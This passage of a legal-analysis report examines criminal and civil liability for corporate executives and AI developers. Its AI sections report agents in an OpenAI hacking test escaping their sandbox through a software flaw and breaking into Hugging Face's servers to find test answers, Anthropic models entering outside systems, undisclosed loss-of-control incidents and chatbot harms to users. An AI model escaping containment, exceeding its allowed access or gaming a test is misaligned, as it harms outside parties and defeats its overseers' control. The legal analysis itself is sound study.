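| Recklessly causing one death | 18 | 27 to 33 months |
| Recklessly causing nine deaths | 18 + 5 = 23 | 46 to 57 months |
| Fraud with losses above $550 million | 7 + 30 = 37 | 210 to 262 months |

The sentencing guidelines add up to 30 offense levels for lost money but no more than five for additional deaths. Judges start from the resulting ranges but need not follow them.

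When a food offence involves fraud, as Parnell's did, the sentencing guidelines require the judge to use the fraud calculation if it gives a higher result. The judge found that Parnell's customers had lost more than $100 million, largely from recalling and destroying products made with his peanuts. That loss and the large number of victims raised the recommended sentence far above what the food offence alone could have justified. The calculation depended mainly on money, though the deaths made the case notorious and may have influenced the judge.

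Sentences also depend on the maximum Congress sets for each crime, which neither the guidelines nor a judge can raise. Wire fraud, or fraud carried out through electronic communications, carries up to 20 years per count. Blankenship's conspiracy to violate safety rules carried at most one year, however many people died.

Defenders of the present system can argue that it punishes intent. A fraudster chooses to cheat someone, whereas most managers who break a safety rule hope that nothing will happen. That is a good reason to give the DeCosters shorter sentences than Parnell. It does not explain Blankenship's sentence, because the jury found that he had conspired to break mine-safety rules wilfully. His sentence was short because Congress had made wilful violations a misdemeanour.

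Ease of proof also affects which crimes prosecutors charge. A false certificate or an altered report is itself evidence, and money is easy to count, while a homicide charge can fail if prosecutors cannot prove that the defendant's conduct caused the death. Prosecutors have therefore preferred to charge fraud even when the conduct was serious because it endangered people.

These comparisons are limited because six famous defendants are not a representative sample, and they differed in ways unrelated to their crimes. For example, Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty, while Parnell, Holmes and Bankman-Fried were convicted at trial, which usually leads to a longer sentence. German judges also impose shorter terms than American ones for most crimes. Blankenship's trial is better evidence than any comparison between defendants, because one jury considered both safety charges and investor charges against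 the same man, and the investor charges carried far heavier penalties.

### Technology executives punished for their own decisions

Joe Sullivan was Uber's head of security when two hackers stole data about 57 million passengers and drivers in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath ten days before he learned of the new one. He did not tell the FTC about the new breach. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

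Uber's new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. Uber received a non-prosecution agreement and helped prosecutors with the case. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. An Uber lawyer who had worked on the hackers' agreements testified against him under immunity.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison for Sullivan, but the judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The judge considered Sullivan's character and the novelty of the case, but warned that the next security chief to do the same should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Some security specialists thought Sullivan had taken the blame for a decision his superiors shared, since he had told Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, about the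 breach. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Binance also pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. A Justice Department official called the company's plea the largest corporate guilty plea in which the chief executive also pleaded guilty, according to Vedder's *Fireside Chat with Attorney General Merrick Garland*. Binance had let users in countries under American sanctions trade with Americans, and had not reported suspicious transactions, including some linked to terrorist groups.

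Prosecutors wanted Zhao to serve three years in prison. In April 2024 the judge gave him four months, saying he had seen no evidence that anyone told Zhao about particular illegal transactions. Zhao had also accepted responsibility and travelled voluntarily to Seattle from the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He paid a $50 million fine and finished his sentence that September.

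President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted him as part of a "war on cryptocurrency". Critics pointed out that Binance had business links with a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family. Zhao had already served his sentence, so the pardon's main effect was to remove the conviction and some of the obstacles it might have created for his return to the American market.

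### Executives held responsible for what a platform carried

Prosecutors in Europe have gone further and pursued executives over material that users posted on their services. In 2006, teenagers in Turin uploaded a video to Google Video that showed them bullying a disabled classmate. It stayed online for about two months. Google removed it soon after the Italian police complained, and helped the police identify the people responsible.

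In February 2010 a judge in Milan convicted three Google executives of breaking Italy's privacy law, although none of them had seen the video before Google removed it. The judge gave six-month suspended sentences to David Drummond, the chief legal officer; Peter Fleischer, the privacy lawyer; and George Reyes, a former finance chief. The judge acquitted all three, and a fourth employee, of defamation.

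An appeals court overturned the convictions in December 2012, and Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later. The courts reasoned that the person who uploads a video decides how to use the personal data in it, and that a hosting company has no general duty to check content in advance. The outcome protects executives who know nothing about particular material, but offers less protection to those who learn of it and do nothing.

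French prosecutors have concentrated on that second situation. Police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, near Paris in August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation, a stage that requires serious or consistent evidence but is not a finding of guilt. He is suspected of complicity in running a platform that enabled organised groups to make illegal transactions, which carries up to ten years in prison, and of refusing to give the authorities information they requested. Other suspected offences concern drug sales and images of child abuse on the service.

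Durov denies wrongdoing and has called it absurd to hold a chief executive responsible for crimes that users commit. He paid bail of €5 million and at first could not leave France. In March 2025 the judges allowed him to travel to Dubai, where he lives, and that November they lifted the remaining travel restrictions. The case had not reached trial by then. To convict him as an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that he knowingly helped the criminals. Unanswered requests from investigators may help show that he knew, but poor moderation alone would not be enough.

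The Paris investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, began in January 2025 with complaints that the company had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. Prosecutors later widened it to cover X's chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexual images of real people without their consent and posts denying the Holocaust. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris office. Prosecutors summoned Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. X called the search political and denied any offence.

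X's own system, Grok, generated the disputed posts and images at users' request, whereas Google, in the Milan case, had hosted a video that somebody else made. That weakens the argument that X was only a host, but it does not establish what Musk or Yaccarino knew. France would also need US help to bring either of them to trial in person. American extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the US Constitution protects most Holocaust denial as speech.

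### Witnesses, borders and pardons

Most of the successful prosecutions depended on testimony from people who had worked for the defendant. Documents such as Parnell's email can prove what an executive knew, but somebody usually has to explain them to a jury. Witnesses who do so can receive much lighter sentences. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified against him and received two years in prison. Two other FTX executives who testified, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, received no prison term beyond time already served. Ryan Salame, who pleaded guilty to other crimes at FTX but did not cooperate, received seven and a half years.

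Without such bargains, prosecutors might never convict the person in charge. The bargains may still seem unfair, because Ellison had taken part in the main fraud, while Salame's charges concerned political donations and an unlicensed money-transfer business.

Where an executive lives can matter as much as the evidence. Schmidt and Durov were detained because they landed in countries where prosecutors were pursuing them, while Winterkorn avoided an American court by staying at home. An indictment can still restrict an executive's travel for years, but it is a poor substitute for a trial because it doesn't give the public a verdict or the accused a chance to be cleared.

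In the United States, a president can undo a federal sentence at any point. A pardon forgives the crime, whereas a commutation shortens the sentence but leaves the conviction in place. Neither requires approval from a judge or the victims. In March 2025 Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of deceiving investors. The pardon spared Milton a four-year prison sentence he had not begun to serve, and ended prosecutors' request that the court make him pay hundreds of millions of dollars to shareholders.

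Presidents can pardon companies as well. The same month, Trump pardoned three founders of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and the company that owned it, HDR Global Trading, which a judge had fined $100 million two months earlier for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. HDR was apparently the first company to receive a presidential pardon.

A president cannot pardon state crimes, so a state conviction is safer from federal politics. But most of the large corporate cases, including those against Holmes, Bankman-Fried and Zhao, were federal. An executive with enough money and political support may therefore see clemency as realistic, although few applicants succeed. Trump said in January 2026 that he did not intend to pardon Bankman-Fried.

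## Who is guilty when an AI system does the act

The rules for convicting a company usually require that a human being committed the crime. An AI system is not a person in law, so nobody can prosecute it, and it is not an employee or a senior manager whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. If an AI system breaks into a computer and no human at the company committed an offence, prosecutors may have no guilt to attribute to the company. Slabe calls such conduct criminal in substance but unreachable in law, and proposes a new offence to address this gap.

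The gap does not arise in every case. A thief who tells an AI agent to empty other people's bank accounts is as guilty as one who uses any other program. Strict-liability offences also cause little difficulty, because a food company whose automated warehouse ships contaminated eggs has still shipped them. The hard cases are those where the offence requires knowledge or intent and the AI system did something nobody asked it to do.

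### The Hugging Face intrusion and federal hacking law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue*, a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and cut them off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

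California later alleged in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the case notable because apparently no malicious human started the intrusion and nobody directed the agents step by step.

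The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents had no authorisation and obtained information, so the dispute is about intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. He is right about how serious the conduct was, but a court could attribute an employee's intentions to OpenAI, and no court has attributed a model's intentions to its developer.

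In its guidance, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute.

Cohen and her colleagues are more optimistic about a prosecution. They point to section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers reckless damage, and argue that giving a capable model a hacking task, weak safeguards and a route to the internet could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The section applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody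 meant to get in. They would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing data or a system, and copying a dataset does not obviously do that.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have limited bearing on OpenAI's because both defendants meant their software to enter the computers it harmed, while OpenAI apparently meant its models to stay inside the test. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and done far more harm than he expected. In a 2021 civil case, a federal court in Georgia let a driver sue Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged his car.

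Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, suggests another way to prove that a developer knew the risk. He told Johnson that the first developer whose agents hacked an outsider could say it had not known this might happen, but that nobody can say so after the second or third case. OpenAI has since admitted to other incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, its agents also took over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal.

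Kajunju's argument is good evidence of recklessness in any later case, but weaker evidence of intent. A developer can know that a model might attack somebody without meaning it to enter a particular company's servers or being practically certain that it will. The argument also depends on dates, because an incident OpenAI discovered in August cannot show what its staff knew in July.

If internal messages showed that an engineer had noticed the agents inside Hugging Face on the first day and let them continue because the results were useful, prosecutors could then argue that a human had intended the access from that moment. Under respondeat superior, OpenAI would be guilty too, even if company policy forbade what the engineer did. An engineer who strongly suspected that the agents had escaped and deliberately avoided the logs might be guilty through wilful blindness, but a team that only failed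 to check them would not be.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI for illegal hacking. The order makes an investigation more likely, but the president cannot remove a state-of-mind requirement that Congress put in the statute.

### State computer-crime laws

States have their own hacking laws, some of them broader. California's Penal Code section 502 applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to access it. The word "causes" helps prosecutors, since OpenAI set the agents running. They would still have to prove that someone acted knowingly.

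The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under section 502 in San Francisco in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January. Under that section, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

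Section 1714.46 bars the most obvious defence, but only in civil cases, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. If section 502 requires knowledge, LASST must prove it, and OpenAI can respond that nobody knew, which is not the barred defence.

New York makes it a crime to knowingly use a computer without authorisation, or to knowingly cause someone else to do so. The state can also punish conduct that federal law misses. Its highest court upheld the conviction of a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading code, after a federal court had found that he had broken no federal law. But he had copied the code on purpose, so state laws may cover more kinds of conduct than the CFAA without solving the problem of intent.

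| Law | State of mind required | Likely result on the public facts | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No conviction | An employee told the agents to attack, or knew they were inside Hugging Face and let them continue |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intentional access; recklessness about damage | No conviction | The same, plus proof that the agents impaired data or systems |
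| California section 502 | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | Probably no conviction | An employee knew that the agents were reaching outside computers |
| New York unauthorised use | Knowing use, or knowingly causing it | Probably no conviction | The same, plus a sufficient link to New York |
| Reckless endangerment (many states) | Awareness of a serious risk to people | No conviction | The agents entered a system on which people's safety depended, and staff had known of that risk |

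### Staff who had warnings

Suppose a safety engineer had warned her managers that the agents could escape through the one remaining link, and the managers had run the test anyway to meet a deadline. That would probably be reckless, but few laws make it a crime to be reckless about somebody else's data. Crimes of recklessness mostly cover death and injury, and sometimes the destruction of property. If, after the same warning, the agents had entered a hospital's network and a patient had died, the managers could face a manslaughter charge.

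Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it, and the risk assessment. They think such records could defeat a claim of recklessness. This is sensible for a company whose precautions were sound, but a memo showing that the company knew of a danger and accepted it for convenience would be among a prosecutor's best evidence.

The first three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed would be harder to prosecute. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its tests, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some tests connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access.

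If that account is correct, Anthropic's staff didn't know the connection existed, which suggests carelessness. OpenAI's staff knew about their connection and had chosen to weaken the safeguards, so the argument for recklessness is stronger against them. Neither account describes anyone intending an attack. Anthropic's position would be much worse if an employee had recognised a real company's data in the test records and kept quiet, or if someone had reported the faulty settings beforehand and nobody had fixed them.

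### When a chatbot's user dies

Families and states have also accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides and killings through what ChatGPT told users. Florida's civil complaint describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility in these cases. In June 2026, after another family sued over a suicide, the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged people to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

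Manslaughter charges fit AI cases better than hacking charges do, because prosecutors can base them on what humans did and need not treat the chatbot's words as the company's own act. For example, they could rely on a decision to release a product after tests had shown that it encouraged suicidal users. The chatbot would then be a link between that decision and the death, much like a faulty machine. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the people who made the decision were reckless or grossly negligent, and that the decision caused the death.

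Causation is difficult to establish because the user also made a choice. Courts have traditionally treated a free and informed decision by an adult as breaking the chain of causation. In 2007, the House of Lords ruled that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when another adult chose to inject it and died.

American courts have made exceptions. A Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 because she had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself and told him to continue when he had second thoughts. The state's highest court upheld the conviction and rejected her claim that her words were protected speech. Her case shows that words alone can be the legal cause of a death. A young or very ill chatbot user may also have had little real freedom to choose. But Carter knew her boyfriend and what he was about to do, whereas people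 at an AI company may not see a chatbot conversation until after the user has died.

Many states have a separate offence of assisting a suicide. California's applies to anyone who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages one. General awareness that some users are at risk would not meet that test.

If a user kills someone else, the user's own crime is another obstacle, though not always a decisive one. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son shot four students dead at his school. An appeals court had allowed the trials because the shooting was foreseeable. The parents had bought him the gun and failed to act on warning signs, including some on the day of the shooting. They also had a legal duty to control their child, whereas a software company has no general duty to control its customers.

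The closest parallel to the Crumbleys' warnings is what OpenAI reportedly knew before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker allegedly killed eight people. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account, that alarmed employees recommended intervening, and that the company decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

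That would help prove what OpenAI knew. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to report a dangerous user and that a report would have prevented the killings. Canadian law would make one part of the case easier, because it lets prosecutors combine several employees' conduct to prove a crime of negligence, provided the senior officer responsible also fell far short of proper care.

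Criminal facilitation is a lesser charge than manslaughter and does not require proof that the company caused the death. In New York, a person is guilty of it if they believe they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and their help does aid a felony. Prosecutors would need to show that the company believed this about a specific user, not just that it knew a few of its many users were probably planning violence. The company must also hold this belief when it gives the help, so the most important evidence would be anything the chatbot told a user after staff had read that user's messages. The offence does not cover helping with a suicide, because suicide is not a crime.

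In Britain, prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter, since the 2007 Act covers companies that supply services. The offence does not require a guilty employee, so it suits a death involving a chatbot better than most American law does, although courts have used it mainly for physical accidents.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, he accused the company of facilitating the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had allegedly used ChatGPT. The Capitol Forum reports that the investigation also covers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Uthmeier does not appear to have charged anyone. Rohrer (2026) mentioned the criminal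 inquiry on 29 September in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, but the article was about a civil case.

In Florida, as in federal courts, prosecutors normally have to prove that someone who helped with a crime meant it to happen, which would be very hard to show against OpenAI. In September, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He may doubt that the present law is enough, but a prosecutor can also want a clearer statute while believing he already has a case.

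His civil suit, filed on 1 June, has moved further. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". If Florida wins, Altman might have to pay, but he could not go to prison.

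In September a federal judge sent the case back to Florida's state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

Other states have also relied mainly on civil powers. Several sent OpenAI a joint subpoena in June about harm to users, and by November at least eight were suing it over its chatbots. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced an inquiry into the July intrusion. Slabe notes that Alabama's subpoena relied on consumer-protection law.

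### Whether existing law is enough

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University who once worked for New York's attorney general, thinks officials have given up too early. She told the AI critic Gary Marcus in an interview that people in the debate assume no internal document shows responsibility, which nobody outside the companies can know. In Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, she argues that prosecutors investigate a car crash before they know whether anyone committed a crime, and should do the same here. They could subpoena OpenAI to find out whether staff saw the agents starting to misbehave and what warnings they gave. She adds that whistleblowers have already made allegations that could bear on the company's state of mind.

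This is a strong argument for investigating, and it fits the hacking statutes well, because almost every answer under them depends on what particular employees knew. The argument does not establish that OpenAI is guilty, and Teachout does not claim that it does. She acknowledges that many experts who accept the companies' account of the facts expect civil liability and doubt that there was a crime.

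Teachout also thinks civil law offers more possibilities. One is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, even if it was careful. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location and whether its value outweighs its danger. The developers' own warnings about AI could count against them. A test involving hundreds of hacking agents fits these criteria much better than an ordinary chatbot, which is now in common use.

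Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the attribution rule. He argues that companies no longer act only through humans. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system like an employee and its conduct as the company's. Under this rule, OpenAI could not escape liability just because the agents had gone beyond their instructions, any more than Hilton could when its purchasing agent disobeyed his managers.

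His rule could still be hard to apply to the July intrusion. OpenAI had started the agents and could presumably stop them, but it had lost control of where they went. It is also unclear whether the company benefited, because agents that steal the answers to a test make the test useless. A prosecutor might reply that the exercise as a whole was for OpenAI's benefit. Slabe objects that a rule of attribution ignores how good the company's safeguards were. He also points out that an AI system has no state of mind to attribute. Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such a pattern could be difficult and expensive to prove.

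The law professor Elise Bant developed an Australian idea called systems intentionality. She argues that a company's intentions can be seen in the systems it chooses to run, so a court need not look for a mind in the machine or in an employee. If a bank's software charges customers for services they never received, and the bank keeps using it after learning of this, a court could find that the bank intends the charges, even if no employee does.

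Under Bant's approach, a court would look at how OpenAI designed its test: what it rewarded the agents for, which safeguards it removed and what it did when agents misbehaved. The first escape from a test meant to be sealed would be weak evidence that OpenAI intended to attack outsiders, but running the same test unchanged after several escapes would be much stronger evidence.

Australia's High Court used similar reasoning in a 2024 civil case, holding that a training college had acted unconscionably when it removed two safeguards from its enrolment system, knowing that more unsuitable students would end up in debt. Criminal courts have not adopted the idea as a general rule. Australia's federal Criminal Code comes close with its test of corporate culture, but it still requires a human employee, agent or officer to have committed the forbidden act. The idea also risks blurring the difference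 between carelessness and intent, because courts might treat the harm from a badly designed system as intended.

Sceptics think criminal law is the wrong tool, at least until legislators act. Bailey doubts even a new hacking statute would help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to every technology. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) emphasises that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and thinks Congress may need to step in. An article in Just Security explains that criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible, which is harder to justify when the system produces results the operator never intended.

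A weakness of a purely civil approach is that somebody has to sue. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. If victims have good commercial reasons to stay friendly with large developers, private lawsuits will not reliably punish or deter those developers. A state attorney general does not have these commercial reasons to avoid taking action.

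### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

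Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for interference with rights that a whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

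OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson by counting each of its deceptive marketing materials for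 surgical mesh separately.

The case is civil partly because the Unfair Competition Law provides only civil remedies. A civil case also has a lower standard of proof, and Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he nonetheless accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. But section 502 would require knowledge that agents are inside another company's computers, not just that safeguards are inadequate.

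California also treats public nuisance as a misdemeanour, but the usual maximum fine of $1,000 would be too small to matter to OpenAI. A civil order could change how the company runs its tests, which would probably be more useful to the state.

The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a judge can compare what OpenAI told investigators with what it told the public. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends to modern products. California's courts ordered paint manufacturers to pay for removing lead paint from homes under nuisance law, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing.

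A civil suit does not prevent a later prosecution. The state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and this evidence may show whether anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing while they were still inside Hugging Face.

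## Laws and bills that set penalties for AI developers

The main laws written for developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models are California's and New York's statutes and the European Union's AI Act. They allow fines on companies, some very large, but not prison terms for managers. A bill in the US Senate would add prison terms of up to 20 years and the corporate death penalty. Reformers have proposed narrower crimes.

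### Fines under the laws already passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and avoid false statements about those risks. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

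SB 53 mostly penalizes secrecy and broken promises, and leaves the harm itself to other laws. Even its duty to report is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if somebody dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to be reported only under a separate rule, which covers models that deceive their own developer to escape its controls and thereby show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

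New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the act. The attorney general can seek these fines from large developers that fail to file required reports or lie in them. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law.

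Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also make the provider restrict or withdraw the model.

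The AI Act leaves criminal law to the member states. In September 2025, Italy's parliament authorised the government to make it a crime to intentionally or negligently omit safety measures when producing, selling or professionally using AI systems, if the omission puts lives or national security in concrete danger. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have exposed developers to perjury charges for false safety certificates. Its sponsor replaced those charges with civil penalties in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

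Managers can still commit ordinary crimes while developing AI, such as lying to a federal investigator. But a manager does not commit a crime under SB 53 merely by allowing the company to ignore its own safety plan.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban

Sanders and Casar announced their bill, now S. 5493, on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

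According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that also covered systems that only matched people across "a broad range" of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

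Besides this permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the bill's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

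The permanent ban also covers systems that are not superintelligent. Reason quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, including inside their own company. The list includes the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
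- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading developers' current models. The sponsors themselves said in a press release that current AI can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

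Judging by the wording Reason quotes, the objection is sound. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and it probably would not affect a program that only reads X-rays. But the traits would bring the most capable general-purpose models under the bill long before any of them met the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors may want that result, since they say companies have already lost control of such models.

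### Who could go to prison

According to the sponsors' summary, people who violate the bans or the pause, or try to get around them, could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban on precursor traits covers possession and funding as well as development, so the penalty could apply to the chief executive, an investor, or an outside safety tester who has a copy of the model.

S. 5493 would remove the main obstacle to a hacking prosecution over the July intrusion, which is the need to prove that someone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Prosecutors could instead charge people who, at least recklessly, developed or possessed a model with a banned trait. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so its staff would struggle to claim they had never considered that a model might have such a trait.

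Recklessness would be harder to judge when training begins, because developers often cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. A manager who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model will speed up AI research is aware of a risk, but a jury would have to decide whether that risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Reason's complaints about vague traits and recklessness therefore reinforce each other, because a careful manager will more often know of some risk of crossing the line when the line is unclear.

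A defendant could also challenge the law as unconstitutionally vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that juries can usually apply a word like "substantial" to what a defendant actually did. Under S. 5493, juries would have a real model to examine, which would help prosecutors. But deciding whether something "could lead to" superintelligence would still require a prediction about a technology that does not yet exist. A precise test for each trait would answer much of this objection.

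The sponsors say 20 years is similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That is only partly right:

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
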